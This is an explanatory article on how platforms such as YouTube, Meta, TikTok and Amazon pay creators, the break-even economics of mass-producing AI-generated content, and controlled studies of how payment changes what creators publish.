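# Creator payment schemes and the incentive to flood platforms with optimized content

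## How advertising and subscription money reaches creators

A creator payment scheme is the rules by which an online platform pays the people who supply its videos, posts, songs or books. YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X, Spotify and Amazon's Kindle store all run one. The money comes from advertisers, who pay the platform to reach its viewers, and from viewers, who pay subscription fees or send money to creators they like. The platform keeps part of the money and passes on the rest, usually in proportion to some count of attention. The scheme's unit of payment is what the platform counts, such as a view, a minute watched or a page read. This gives creators a reason to supply more of whatever is counted, and some look for the easiest way to do it.

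### From the advertiser to the creator

When an ad plays before a YouTube video, the advertiser pays Google, YouTube's owner. According to YouTube's earnings overview, creators' contracts give them 55% of the net revenue from ads on their videos' pages. Only members of the YouTube Partner Program get this share, and membership requires a minimum audience.

At least three weeks pass between a view and the payment for it, and a platform that spots a fake view in that time can still cancel the earnings. On YouTube, the creator first sees an estimate, which YouTube corrects after a week and again the following month for copyright claims and invalid traffic (views or clicks that no interested person made). June's final sum enters the creator's account between 7 and 12 July, and YouTube pays it out between 21 and 26 July if the balance has reached $100. *YouTube tests reduced payment threshold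 for creators* (Hutchinson, 2026) described an experiment with a $20 minimum.

### Four kinds of scheme

The 55% payment is a share of the revenue from ads shown beside the creator's own item. Two videos with equal audiences can therefore earn quite different sums if advertisers pay more to appear beside one than the other.

A share of a revenue pool works differently. A pool is a sum that the platform gathers over a period and then divides among creators. YouTube uses one for Shorts, its short vertical videos, because ads in the Shorts feed run between videos and belong to neither neighbour. YouTube's policy page on Shorts gives the calculation in four steps, and PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, repeats the page's example in dollars:

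1. YouTube adds up the month's revenue from ads between Shorts. In the example, one country has 100 million views, all on Shorts by paid creators, and $100,000 of advertising.
2. It takes out money for music. Where a Short uses one track, half of the associated revenue goes to music licensing; with two tracks, two thirds goes. A fifth of the Shorts in the example carry one track, which ties $20,000 to them. Half of that, $10,000, leaves for music, and the pool is $90,000.
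3. It divides the pool by views. A creator with 1 million of the 100 million views is allocated 1%, or $900.
4. It applies the revenue share. The creator keeps 45% of the $900, which is $405.

A creator's payment is 45% × pool × (the creator's counted views ÷ all paid creators' counted views). A view is counted if it meets the platform's conditions for payment. YouTube excludes bot views and views of re-uploaded clips or material unsuitable for advertisers.

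In the example, the rate per thousand, which is what a creator receives for each thousand counted views, is 40.5 cents. The "45%" figure overstates creators' share of the advertising money. Of the original $100,000, creators together receive $40,500, music licensing takes $10,000 and YouTube keeps $49,500.

The creator in the example earned no less for using a music track. If YouTube had settled each Short separately, 1 million views would have brought in $1,000 from advertising, $500 would have gone toward music, and the creator would have kept 45% of the remainder, or $225. A creator without music would have kept $450. The pool pays both of them $405, so creators who use no music subsidise those who do. YouTube presents this as a benefit because creators can use a song without losing income. It also says it aims to reward everyone who fills the feed, including creators whose videos had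 no ad next to them.

Some revenue never enters the pool. When a creator outside the program draws views, YouTube keeps the associated ad money or spends it on music licences, so it can benefit from videos whose creators it doesn't pay. From February 2027, when an advertiser targets a Shorts ad at a group of five or fewer channels, those channels will earn 45% of the ad's revenue directly instead of through the pool, according to YouTube's page on its new terms.

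YouTube also pools part of its revenue from Premium, a subscription that removes ads. It announced in August 2026 that 30% of net revenue from Premium goes into one pool and 60% of net revenue from the cheaper Premium Lite goes into another. It allocates each pool by members' watch time and views, and creators keep 55% of the money allocated to long-form videos and 45% of the money allocated to Shorts. The table applies those percentages to the American prices in NewscastStudio's *YouTube tightens Partner Program requirements, raises bar for Shorts monetization* (2026). The amounts are upper limits because net revenue is lower than the price.

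| Plan | Monthly price | Into the pool | Creators' part if the member watches only long-form | Creators' part if the member watches only Shorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | $15.99 | $4.80 | $2.64 | $2.16 |
| Premium Lite | $8.99 | $5.39 | $2.97 | $2.43 |

Creators receive more from YouTube's cheaper Lite plan than from Premium. This may be because only Premium includes a music service, though NewscastStudio notes that YouTube has not given that as the reason.

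The Shorts pool uses pro-rata division, so every paid creator's share depends on everyone else's views. Per-user division, the main alternative for subscription services, splits each subscriber's fee only among the creators that subscriber watched or heard.

With a bonus or fixed fund, the platform decides how much to spend, and no published percentage ties the sum to advertising or fees. Amazon pays authors in its Kindle subscription service this way. It sets a fund each month and divides it by pages read, so the rate per page changes monthly. Breed, in *KU or wide, and how I'd decide*, puts the rate at about half a US cent, so a reader who finishes a 300-page book earns its author about $1.50. If subscribers read twice as many pages and Amazon left the fund alone, the rate would halve. An advertising pool is less vulnerable to this because more viewing usually means more ads. Caron (2026),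 in *Kindle+ for Authors*, explains that in October 2026 Amazon renamed the service from Kindle Unlimited to Kindle+ and began paying for audiobook listening from the same fund. Unless the fund grows to match, these payments will lower the rate per page.

Bonuses can reward things other than attention. In March 2026, Meta started a bonus program to attract creators with followings elsewhere to Facebook. Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026) offers $1,000 a month for three months to creators with at least 100,000 followers on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and $3,000 to those with more than a million. By November, Meta had extended the program to Brazil at much lower rates, according to Hutchinson's *Facebook expands Creator Fast Track program to Brazil* (2026). YouTube is testing a monthly bonus for Shorts creators who keep to a steady upload schedule, plus an additional bonus for views, according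 to Net Influencer's *YouTube Pilots Monthly Shorts Bonus Program Tied To Upload Consistency And Views* (2026). The upload bonus pays for output regardless of views, but YouTube limits the risk by making the program invitation-only.

Facebook's main program and TikTok's also fit best under this heading, although both pay by performance. Facebook shows creators an approximate rate per thousand "qualified" views, meaning the views it counts. But Meta does not disclose how it weighs the signals behind a payment, as the media scholar Toija Cinque points out in *Why Meta is paying for controversial content* (2026). TikTok names its factors without giving their weights. The Blog Herald's *TikTok's Creator Rewards Program and YouTube's new watch-hour wall* (2026) lists them as originality, play duration, search value and engagement, and only videos longer than a minute qualify. Creators on either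 platform can therefore see their rate change without knowing why.

The simplest kind of payment comes directly from the audience. On YouTube, a viewer can buy a monthly channel membership, pay to have a message highlighted during a live stream (Super Chat), or pay for a highlighted comment under a video (Super Thanks). YouTube gives the creator 70% of the net revenue from all three. Views earn the creator nothing through these features unless a viewer chooses to pay.

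### How the programs grew

Bloggers received a share of ad revenue before video creators did. Google's AdSense, which opened in 2003, let website owners display ads by pasting in a piece of code, and gave them part of what advertisers paid. YouTube offered video creators the same arrangement through its partner program in 2007.

Short video disrupted the arrangement because a feed that viewers swipe through has no obvious place for an ad tied to one clip. TikTok opened a Creator Fund in 2020, and YouTube followed with a temporary Shorts Fund. A fixed sum pays less per view as the number of views grows. Fortune (2023) compared the platforms that June and judged that TikTok's fund had failed to pay creators meaningfully. By then YouTube had dropped its own fund. Google's *Made on YouTube* had announced that Shorts would switch to revenue sharing in early 2023 and predicted that most recipients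 of the old fund would earn more.

Meta tested sharing ad revenue from reels, its short videos, in 2022. Fortune (2023) reported that in May 2023 it began testing payments based on the performance of the reels themselves, regardless of how the ads around them performed. In 2024 Meta introduced a single program, Facebook Content Monetization, to replace its separate schemes for ads on reels, ads within longer videos and performance bonuses. The program also pays for photos and plain text, which cost far less to make than video. X, formerly Twitter, began sharing revenue in 2023 from ads shown among the replies to a creator's posts, and has changed its rules several times since.

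TikTok revised its formula in March 2024. According to The Blog Herald, TikTok said the new system would reward clear and engaging content "rather than favoring accounts with an excessive amount of videos".

YouTube's program is by far the largest. The company has paid creators, artists and media companies over $100 billion in four years, according to its chief executive's annual letter for 2026. That averages about $25 billion a year. The comparable figure in 2022 was $50 billion over three years. Individual creators get only part of this money. Net Influencer's *YouTube Says It Paid Music Industry $8B in a Year* reports that the music industry received more than $8 billion in the twelve months to June 2025, about a third of the yearly average. The program has more than 3 million members, and many earn almost nothing. According to NewscastStudio, a YouTube vice president told creators that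 some channels make a few cents from Shorts in a slow month. Direct payments from viewers are small by comparison. *YouTube news viewing passed 35 billion hours in 2025* (Rijo, 2026) reports that channel memberships have brought creators over $1.5 billion in five years.

Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025, up 35% from the year before. Reels accounted for 60% of that, and the remaining $1.2 billion or so went to Stories, photos and text posts. Meta (2026) reports revenue of $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twenty times what Facebook paid creators in all of 2025.

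### Other reasons to post

A creator's income from a platform is roughly the number of counted views multiplied by the rate paid for each. The payment rule determines the rate and which views count. The ranking algorithm, the software that chooses what each person sees next, largely determines the number of views. People often attribute the effects of one to the other. Cinque separates three decisions at Facebook: whether a post may stay up, how widely the platform recommends it, and whether it earns money. A post can stay up without being recommended or earning money, or it can be widely recommended and earn nothing because its creator is outside the payment program. Demonetization, which means ending payment for an item or account while leaving it online, changes only the last of these decisions and need not reduce the creator's audience.

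Platforms sometimes combine pay with extra reach. Meta's Fast Track, for example, gives its recruits both, and the pay is guaranteed. If those creators post more, nobody can tell from that alone whether the pay or the reach motivated them.

Some money reaches creators outside the payment scheme. In a brand deal, a company pays a creator a negotiated price to feature its product. Creators also sell merchandise and earn commission on goods they recommend. A creator can live on this income without earning anything from the platform, but still has the same incentive to chase views because sponsors pay for audiences.

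People with a cause or a grudge also value attention when it brings no money. Cinque describes an investigation by Australia's ABC News Verify, which found that Facebook had paid accounts described as having white nationalist, neo-Nazi or anti-vaccine links. Some of those people would surely have posted unpaid. Payment gave them another reason to produce whatever performed best, but how much it added would have to be measured and can't be inferred from the posts' existence.

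### Terms for the abuses

Three terms for abuse overlap in ordinary use but have different meanings here. Engagement bait is content built to draw clicks, replies or shares through provocation, false promises or direct requests. Payout farming means producing content or running accounts mainly to collect platform payments, with little regard for what the audience gets. An inauthentic account is one whose operator misleads people about who runs it, where it is run from or why.

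Engagement bait, inauthentic pages and payout farms are separate categories, as one case shows. A reporter for Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found 95 Facebook pages, with more than 7.7 million followers in total, that regularly posted engagement bait in the form of made-up headlines. Meta removed 81 of them, saying that fake accounts managed them or that they posed as American while posting about politics and social issues. Those 81 were therefore inauthentic. The headlines don't show whether any of the 95 was a payout farm, because that depends on whether the owners wanted Facebook's payments, visitors to their own website, or influence. Cinque's "meme factories" are a clearer example of farming. Their operators, in Indonesia, India and China, post on pages supporting One Nation, an Australian party, without really knowing who its leader is.

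AI slop is low-effort content generated in bulk with AI. The label is disputed because people can also use AI for careful work, and because bulk rubbish existed long before AI. The same ambiguity affects estimates of how common slop is. PPC Land cites research from December 2025 which found that roughly a third of a new Shorts feed was "low-quality or artificially generated", a category that covers both careful AI animations and lazy clips filmed on a phone.

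## Calculating whether mass production pays, before and after generative AI

Payout farming makes money if the average item earns more than it costs, by enough to pay for the accounts that post it:

profit = items × (average counted views × rate per thousand ÷ 1,000 − cost per item) − cost of accounts

The number of items depends on how fast the farm can produce them and how many each account can post before the platform's spam filters react. Average counted views are the farm's total counted views divided by all its items, including those that get few views. The ranking algorithm largely determines this average, as it does for any creator. Under a given payment rule, the rate per thousand views rises and falls with what advertisers will pay to reach the people watching. The cost per item covers labour, software and waste, so discarding half the output doubles the cost of each item the farm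 keeps. The cost of accounts covers building or buying accounts that the platform will pay, and replacing those the platform closes.

A hypothetical content farm posts 6,000 short videos a month, which average 5,000 counted views each and earn $0.10 per thousand views. That makes 30 million views and $3,000 in revenue, or 50 cents a video, so the farm breaks even if each video costs 50 cents to make. If a video costs $5, the farm spends $30,000 and loses $27,000. If a video costs 10 cents, the farm spends $600 and gains $2,400 before account costs.

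At this rate, a video that costs $5 to make has to average 50,000 counted views to break even, while one that costs 10 cents needs only 1,000.

Account costs could easily use up the $2,400. If each account posts ten videos a day, the farm needs 20 accounts, and it loses money if they cost more than $120 a month each to maintain.

### What a thousand views pay

In February 2023, two weeks after YouTube began sharing ad revenue from Shorts, Sternlicht asked creators what they had earned (*YouTube unleashed a new weapon in the short-form video wars*, 2023). The couple behind a comedy channel had made about $12,000, and their videos had drawn 979 million views in the previous 28 days. If half of those views fell in the two paid weeks, the couple earned roughly 2.5 cents per thousand. At that rate, the example farm earns $750 a month and spends $600, for a profit of $150, or $7.50 for each of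 its 20 accounts. The estimate is rough, and the rate per paid view would be higher if the 979 million includes views that YouTube didn't count for payment.

Rates seem to have risen since. AIR Media-Tech's *YouTube Shorts RPM in 2026 by country and niche*, published by a company that works with over 3,000 creators, reports a median of 7 to 20 cents per thousand counted views in most subjects, across 274 channels. Music channels earned far more, at $0.97 to $1.48. vidIQ's *YouTube Shorts Monetization in 2026* gives a lower typical rate of 3 to 10 cents. Both companies sell services to creators, and channels that work with an agency may earn more than most. The example farm's rate of 10 cents is plausible for 2026 but not conservative.

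Much of the spread comes from where the viewers live. The table applies AIR Media-Tech's country rates to the example farm, still assuming 5,000 views a video and a production cost of 10 cents.

| Viewers' country | Rate per thousand | Revenue per video (the break-even cost) | Monthly result before account costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $0.328 | $1.64 | +$9,240 |
| United Kingdom | $0.166 | $0.83 | +$4,380 |
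| France | $0.102 | $0.51 | +$2,460 |
| Brazil | $0.045 | $0.23 | +$750 |
| Philippines | $0.023 | $0.12 | +$90 |
| Indonesia | $0.012 | $0.06 | −$240 |
| India | $0.008 | $0.04 | −$360 |

Pay rates depend on the viewer's country, not the creator's. A content farm in Jakarta that reaches Americans earns the American rate, which gives it a reason to pass as American. AIR Media-Tech advises honest creators to translate their Shorts for countries with high rates. Rates also peak in the last quarter of the year and can drop sharply in January, according to vidIQ.

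Long videos pay much more per view than Shorts. *A Million Views On YouTube Might Not Pay As Much As You Think* (Stinson, 2026) reports that channels in YouTube's partner program average $2,000 to $4,000 per million views, with a median of $2.30 per thousand. According to AIR Media-Tech, most channels need 11,000 to 34,000 Shorts views to earn what 1,000 long-form views bring. If Shorts pay 10 cents per thousand views, long videos would pay $1.10 to $3.40 per thousand, a range that includes Stinson's median.

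At $2.30 per thousand views, a long video with 5,000 views would earn $11.50, so the example farm could profit even if each video cost $5 to make. But those views are harder to get than on Shorts, because people usually have to choose a long video, whereas the Shorts feed plays the next clip to anyone who swipes.

### Why most of the videos can fail

Most videos can get far fewer views than the average of 5,000. Suppose that six of the example farm's 6,000 videos get 4 million views each and the rest get about 1,000 each. The average is still 5,000. The six hits earn $2,400, and the other 5,994 videos together earn about $600, which just covers the month's production costs. All the profit therefore comes from the six hits, or one in every thousand videos.

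The farm can't tell in advance which videos those will be, but each upload returns 50 cents on average. At a cost of $5 per video, the farm would lose an average of $4.50 on each, but at 10 cents it makes sense to upload as many as possible. Uploading in bulk also makes the income steadier. Someone who posts 20 videos a month at these odds has a 2% chance of a hit, while the farm has a 94% chance of at least three.

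*How to Build a Faceless YouTube Channel* (Karo and Rusnok, 2026) describes two channels that earned nothing, both run by Daniel Rusnok, a software engineer. On one, for less than a month, AI chose each subject, wrote the script and produced the video, and no person checked the result before publication. The 42 Shorts drew 1,609 views, about 38 each, and the channel gained five subscribers. On the other, about Czech history, Rusnok approved every storyboard and reworked most of the videos. Its most popular Short got 745 views.

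If each video has a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a hit, 42 videos would include a hit only 4% of the time, so Rusnok's result is about what the lottery model predicts. The result is also consistent with YouTube giving new, repetitive channels almost no distribution, in which case another 6,000 videos would have flopped too. Lottery tickets win or lose independently, but a farm's videos share accounts, templates and subjects, so whatever makes one fail may make them all fail.

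Honest creators buy tickets too. AIR Media-Tech suggests trying one Short a day, then three, then ten, and keeping what works.

### What generation costs

On Google's price list for developers, an image costs 2 cents from Imagen 4 Fast and 3.4 cents from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Image, or 1.7 cents from Gemini with slower batch processing. Synthetic speech costs 3 cents a minute, or half that in batches. A 30-second music clip costs 4 cents and a full song 8 cents. A script for a short video comes to less than a tenth of a cent. OpenAI charged half a cent for a low-quality image from *GPT Image 1 mini*, which it has since deprecated.

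At batch prices, five of the 1.7-cent images and half a minute of narration cost about 9 cents, so the example farm's 10-cent video is a narrated slideshow. At standard prices, the same video would cost 12 or 18 cents, depending on the image model.

Video costs more, and prices vary widely. Google charges from 5 cents a second for Veo 3.1 Lite to 40 cents for the standard Veo 3.1. *Google Releases Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports a price of 7 cents a second for another Google model, a cut of about 30%. The *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, lists prices from 30 cents to $30 a minute. The cheapest model listed, Agnes-Video-V2.0, came last in blind votes by users.

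Chinese companies are cutting prices quickly. In October, the technology site 钛媒体 reported that Vidu Q4 Preview had launched at prices from 0.09 yuan a second (*价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*, 2026). A month later, the news outlet 界面 reported that MAGI-2 could make 30 seconds of high-definition video with sound for 0.5 yuan a second, a tenth of the price of a rival model (*Sand.ai发布MAGI-2，1080P每秒0.5元*, 2026). The table converts these prices at seven yuan to the dollar and uses the example farm's original revenue of 50 cents a video.

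| A 30-second video made with | Generation cost | Example farm's monthly result before account costs |
|---|---|---|
| Five images and narration, batch price | $0.09 | +$2,500 |
| Agnes-Video-V2.0 | $0.15 | +$2,100 |
| Vidu Q4 Preview, lowest price | $0.39 | +$700 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite, 720p | $1.50 | −$6,000 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, 720p | $2.10 | −$9,600 |
| MAGI-2, 1080p | $2.14 | −$9,900 |
| Veo 3.1, standard | $12.00 | −$69,000 |

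In 2026, only the cheapest fully generated video fell below the example farm's break-even cost. Better pictures may attract more viewers, but a $2.10 video breaks even at 21,000 views, so the farm's audience would need to grow more than fourfold. At the 2023 rate of 2.5 cents per thousand views, a video earns 12.5 cents, and only the slideshow covers its cost.

The farm could also save money by making shorter clips, because the Shorts pool pays per view regardless of length. Ten seconds of video from Veo 3.1 Lite cost 50 cents. TikTok pays only for videos longer than a minute, which limits this saving because a minute from the same model costs $3.

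Text costs the least to generate relative to what it can earn. A 300-page book is roughly 100,000 tokens, the word fragments AI companies bill by, and Google charges about 25 cents to generate that many with one of its cheaper text models. Amazon pays about $1.50 for a single complete reading, about six times that cost.

### Labour, wages and exchange rates

None of these prices includes human work. *Examining AI-generated historical narratives and their reception* (2026) discusses creators whose AI videos went viral on TikTok by showing historical events from the viewpoint of someone who was there. They reported spending 4 to 8 hours on each video, researching it with ChatGPT, generating images and animating them. At 4 hours each, 6,000 videos would take 150 people about a month of full-time work. A video can cost 10 cents only if hardly anyone checks it before it is published.

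Checking each video for one minute takes the example farm 100 hours a month. At $15 an hour, that costs $1,500 and leaves the farm with $900. At $2 an hour, it costs $200 and leaves $2,200. If checking takes ten minutes per video, the farm loses $12,600 at the higher wage but still makes $400 at the lower one. Labour-intensive farming therefore suits places where wages are low. Software costs about the same everywhere, so automation narrows the production-cost advantage of those places.

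The profit is still worth more in some places than in others. The $150 that the example farm clears at the 2023 rate would tempt few people in New York, but it is worth having where it is a large part of a month's pay. If advertisers pay in dollars and the local currency loses half its value, the same payment also buys up to twice as much at home until local prices catch up.

### Whether cheap production must lead to flooding

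AI lowers the cost of making videos but doesn't give people more time to watch them. *Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that people will generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion AI videos in 2026. The lower figure is mostly a sum of counts published by the providers, and Grok Imagine alone accounts for 3.8 billion. Many of these videos are private or discarded experiments. But if people posted all 6.2 billion as Shorts and each drew 5,000 views, the total would be 31 trillion views, more than two fifths of a year's viewing at the 200 billion Shorts views a day that AIR Media-Tech cites. The profit formula's assumption of 5,000 views per video therefore can't hold if everyone mass-produces videos.

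The argument for expecting a flood is that farms have a reason to post more videos as long as the average video earns more than it costs. Each new video takes views from the others, so farms stop adding videos when average revenue falls to the cost of making one. Suppose all the farms together capture 3 billion counted views a month, worth $300,000 at 10 cents per thousand. At $5 per video, that revenue covers 60,000 videos with an average of 50,000 views each; at 10 cents per video, it covers 3 million with an average of 1,000.

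This flood of uploads need not change what people see, because in this example the farms' share of viewing stays the same throughout. To raise that share, the farms need distribution, which the ranking algorithm controls. If the algorithm shows most of the 3 million videos to nobody, the main harms are higher storage costs for the platform and more difficulty for newcomers, whose work the platform has to pick out from all the uploads.

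Accounts are also scarce, because one with real followers and a clean record takes time to build, while AI can generate a video in minutes. Suppose an eligible account costs $100 a month and can be used to post 300 videos in that time. That adds 33 cents to each video, more than three times the cost of generating it, so the same $300,000 pays for about 690,000 videos instead of 3 million. When generation is this cheap, making accounts harder to replace limits volume more than any likely change in the price of AI.

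### Models of human and AI creators competing

These sums treat all creators as farms. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, model human creators who can either make content themselves, some more cheaply than others, or use AI for nothing. They adapt the Tullock contest, a standard model in which each player's chance of a prize equals their share of everyone's effort. Here the prize is attention, and a human creator's share of it is:

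own content ÷ (all human content + number of AI users × content per AI user)

"Content" combines quantity and quality in one number, so a lot of poor work can count as much as a little good work. If humans have made 20 units and each AI user adds 10, a person who made 10 of those 20 gets a quarter of the attention when there are two AI users and a tenth when there are eight. The amount each AI user adds depends on how much human work there is for the AI to learn from.

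With a single topic, and under some conditions on how fast AI learns and attention grows, the model has a stable outcome in which the creators with the highest costs use AI and the most efficient keep working by hand. The share of AI users grows with the number of creators and the quality of the AI, and shrinks when more attention is available. In simulations, better AI reduced the total output and earnings of human creators, but the average human who remained did better than before because the weaker competitors had switched. With several topics, there may be no stable outcome. Yao and colleagues construct a case in which two creators keep switching between AI and manual work.

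*How to Strategize Human Content Creation in the Era of GenAI?* (2024) reaches a bleaker result. In its model, AI keeps catching up, and human creation eventually stops on every topic.

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) focuses on variety. In its model, viewers and creators all care about one topic, such as pictures of a dog playing with a tennis ball, but differ in exactly what they like. A creator can pay to make a picture that matches their own taste, or take a free one at random from an AI model that produces some kinds more often than others. A picture earns more when its kind has many viewers and few pictures. In one version of the formula, a picture earns twice as much when its kind has four viewers per picture as when it has one, and half as much when there is one viewer for every four pictures. Without intervention, most creators use AI, so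 some kinds of picture flood the platform, others run short, and viewers engage less overall.

Chaimanowong proposes a fixed bonus for every item whose revenue reaches a threshold. Revenue is highest for kinds of pictures that have many viewers but little supply, and these are mostly kinds that AI seldom produces. The bonus therefore draws people into making them, without the platform needing an AI detector. Some AI content remains in any stable outcome. Some combinations of bonus and threshold have no stable outcome, because creators who come for the bonus can make so many pictures of one kind that revenue per item falls below the threshold and the bonus disappears.

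Neither model can represent a payout farm. Chaimanowong allows each creator one item, and Yao and colleagues give each AI user one fixed amount of content, but the example farm's whole advantage is that it can post 6,000 items. A bonus per item might even help the farm. If YouTube paid an extra $100 for every Short that earned over $100, the farm would get the bonus for its six hits, and the average value of its Shorts would rise from 50 to 60 cents each.

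*Why Slop Matters* (2026) makes the opposite prediction about niches. It argues that people want far more specialised content than humans can supply, because most of the audiences are too small to pay for the work. The break-even figures support this, since a subject with 3,000 interested viewers can sustain a 10-cent video but not a $5 one. The disagreement is over whether a short instruction to an AI is enough to satisfy an unusual taste. If it is, niches gain. Chaimanowong assumes that anything beyond the model's usual output takes effort, and the 4 to 8 hours behind those TikTok history videos suggest that this is right for polished work. A sentence of instruction may be enough for a slideshow about an obscure model of tractor.

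Whether good work survives also depends on whether viewers can recognise it. In *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026), providers choose how much effort to put in and audiences choose how selective to be. Quality lasts if audiences can tell good items from bad ones and effort is rewarded. Otherwise low effort and indiscriminate viewing take over, even from a good starting point. Low-quality content can also make good items harder to find, so being selective takes more effort. In a feed that chooses the next clip, the ranking algorithm does much of the selecting.

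## What controlled comparisons show payment does to content

The profit formula explains when a farm gains by posting more, but it doesn't predict how the work of ordinary creators changes when a platform starts paying them. Comparing paid creators with unpaid ones is misleading because neither the platform nor the creators choose at random who gets paid.

Science Feedback's *Online misinformation pays. Why?* reports that 55.6% of eligible low-credibility YouTube channels earned advertising money, compared with 75.0% of high-credibility ones. It is more likely that YouTube reviews applicants and turns away some unreliable ones than that payment makes channels more reliable. Selection is a worse problem on Facebook because Meta invites creators without publishing its criteria, as Cinque notes, so researchers can't tell which unpaid accounts would make a fair comparison.

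Comparing the same creators before and after a change has a different weakness, because other things change too. Social Media Today quotes Meta as saying that time spent watching original Reels "approximately doubled" between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate the effect of Meta's rules from general growth in Reels.

A few studies avoid these problems by using a comparison group that shows roughly what would have happened without the payment. They cover blogs, YouTube channels and online novels. There seems to be no comparable study of payments on X, Facebook or TikTok.

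### A revenue share for Chinese bloggers

Sina, a large Chinese web portal, hosted blogs without ads for two years. In September 2007 it announced that bloggers could carry ads and keep half the revenue. It had kept the plan secret, so bloggers couldn't adapt in advance. Sun and Zhu (2013), in *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization*, compared 4,200 bloggers who joined after April 2008, when Sina opened the program to everyone, with 26,974 who didn't join. Their data included 4.4 million posts, and they classed a post as popular if it carried one of that month's 150 most-viewed tags, such as "stock market" or "gossip".

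| Popular posts as a share of all posts | Before the announcement | After the program opened to all | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloggers who joined | 27.9% | 41.2% | +13.3 points |
| Bloggers who didn't | 12.1% | 12.5% | +0.4 points |

The two groups differed by 15.8 points before anyone earned anything. Someone who looked only at the later figures would attribute a 28.7-point difference to the program, more than twice its likely effect.

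Sun and Zhu used difference-in-differences, which subtracts one group's change from the other's. On these averages, the result is 12.9 points. The subtraction removes lasting differences between the groups and the effects of events that affected both, such as the Sichuan earthquake of May 2008. It does not correct for an earlier trend, if the bloggers who joined were already moving towards popular subjects faster than the rest.

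The size of the effect therefore depends on the analysis. The increase is 7 to 8 points when measured from the day each blogger joined, and 9 to 13 when measured from the announcement, because some bloggers changed their subjects before they applied. For the 13-point estimate, Sun and Zhu used only the variation in joining that they could predict from how long and how often someone had blogged, since both helped a blogger reach the audience Sina required. The estimate is valid if neither is linked to a change of subject in any other way, which can't be proved. When Sun and Zhu instead matched participants with similar non-participants, they got 10 to 16 points.

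About half of the 13 points came from three subjects: sexual content (2.6 points), the stock market (2.4) and celebrities (1.6).

Participants' posts also improved on all four of the study's measures of quality: bookmarks, length, pictures and videos. The average participant's posts grew from about 1,000 to 1,090 characters and went from 0.4 to 2.4 pictures, while non-participants' posts became shorter and had fewer pictures. Neither the change in subjects nor the rise in quality faded during the study, although participants had belonged to the program for only six months on average.

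Most of these bloggers stood to earn very little. Sina paid about 69 US cents per thousand ad views, so a blogger with the minimum audience of 700 page views a week would have earned roughly 48 cents a week. Some of the effect came from bloggers trying to qualify. Those who were below the entry threshold when Sina announced the program changed their subjects most. In one version of the analysis, their share of popular posts rose by 14.8 points, against 7.3 for those already above it.

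### Losing payment on YouTube

In February 2018 YouTube began to require members to have 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year, and removed those who fell short. Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh (2023), in *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply*, used the subscriber cut-off as a natural experiment, with a regression discontinuity design. A channel with 980 subscribers is much like one with 1,020, except that the smaller one lost its income, so if behaviour jumps at the cut-off, the loss of membership is probably the cause.

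They followed 484 German channels with between 900 and 1,200 subscribers for six months after the change.

| Measure | Estimated effect of losing membership | Average channel in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Videos uploaded per month | −2.8 | 3.2 |
| Likes as a share of likes and dislikes | −4.8 points | 91% |
| Different keywords used per month | −25.4 | 41.6 |

In the six months before the change, the researchers found no significant jump at 1,000 subscribers in any of the three, which is reassuring. Other checks are less so. With a narrower range of subscribers the estimates stay about as large but are no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. With a wider range they shrink a good deal, and only the keyword result remains significant. The effect on likes is weak even in the main version. And 46% of the channels in the researchers' first round of data had left YouTube by the second,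 in late 2020, so the study describes the ones that stayed. (A statistical correction for the departures didn't change the results.)

The keyword count is also a doubtful measure of diversity. Creators attach keywords to each video, so a channel that uploads fewer videos will normally use fewer keywords in a month, even if its mix of subjects stays the same. The better-supported finding is that these channels probably uploaded less.

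Money may not have been the reason. YouTube said that 99% of the channels it removed had earned less than $100 in the previous year, and 90% had earned less than $2.50 in the last month. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues suggest that creators missed their status as YouTube partners. In support, they found that longer-established channels cut their uploads by 3.8 a month, while newer ones showed no clear change. Hopes of future income may have mattered too. In either case, the study measures the effect of losing status and pay together, and people may react more strongly to losing something than to gaining it.

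### Why ads pushed YouTubers away from the mainstream

Ad money drew bloggers on Sina towards crowded subjects, but *Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2024) found the opposite among more than 15,000 German YouTubers.

In 2015, a YouTube video shorter than ten minutes could have only one ad break, while a longer one could have any number. Many creators didn't know this until November of that year, when a new tool made the rule clear. Kerkhof compared YouTubers who then made more long videos with those who didn't. The YouTubers most interested in money might have been the first to lengthen their videos, so the analysis relies on how close each YouTuber's typical video had already been to ten minutes, which affected how easily they could switch. Kerkhof counted a video as mainstream if it used any of the 1% of keywords with the most views in its category. Being able to add more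 ad breaks cut the probability that a video was mainstream by about 20 percentage points.

Kerkhof argues that an ad break works like a price. Viewers who dislike the ads can easily switch if dozens of channels review the same phone, but they have fewer alternatives to a channel about restoring a rare make of tractor. Sina's ads were small pop-ups that vanished after two or three seconds, so they barely bothered people, and bloggers could write about popular topics without driving readers away.

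If this is right, the ad format helps determine whether payment narrows or widens the range of subjects creators cover. Shorts carry no ads of their own, so viewers can't escape the ads by switching to a competitor. This resembles Sina's situation more than the one Kerkhof studied, so I would expect paid Shorts to concentrate on popular subjects, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Paying by the sale or by the word

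*Competition, Contracts, and Worker Efforts in Creative Production* (Wu and Zhu, 2018) compares two ways of paying novelists on a Chinese website where they publish chapter by chapter. Some received a share of what readers paid, and others received a fixed price per word. In April 2014, a government campaign against pornography closed dozens of rival sites that specialised in romance. Their authors moved to this site, and the number of new romance novels there nearly tripled, while other genres grew only modestly.

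Wu and Zhu measured the effect of this competition on romance novels already under contract, using the other genres as the comparison. They judged a book's novelty from nearly a million reader reviews. On average, authors wrote almost twice as many characters a month and published 28% more chapters, but novelty barely changed. Authors with a revenue share raised both their output and novelty, while the effects on authors paid a fixed price per word were too small to distinguish from zero. The published version, *Competition, Contracts, and Creativity* (2022), again reports a weak average effect on novelty.

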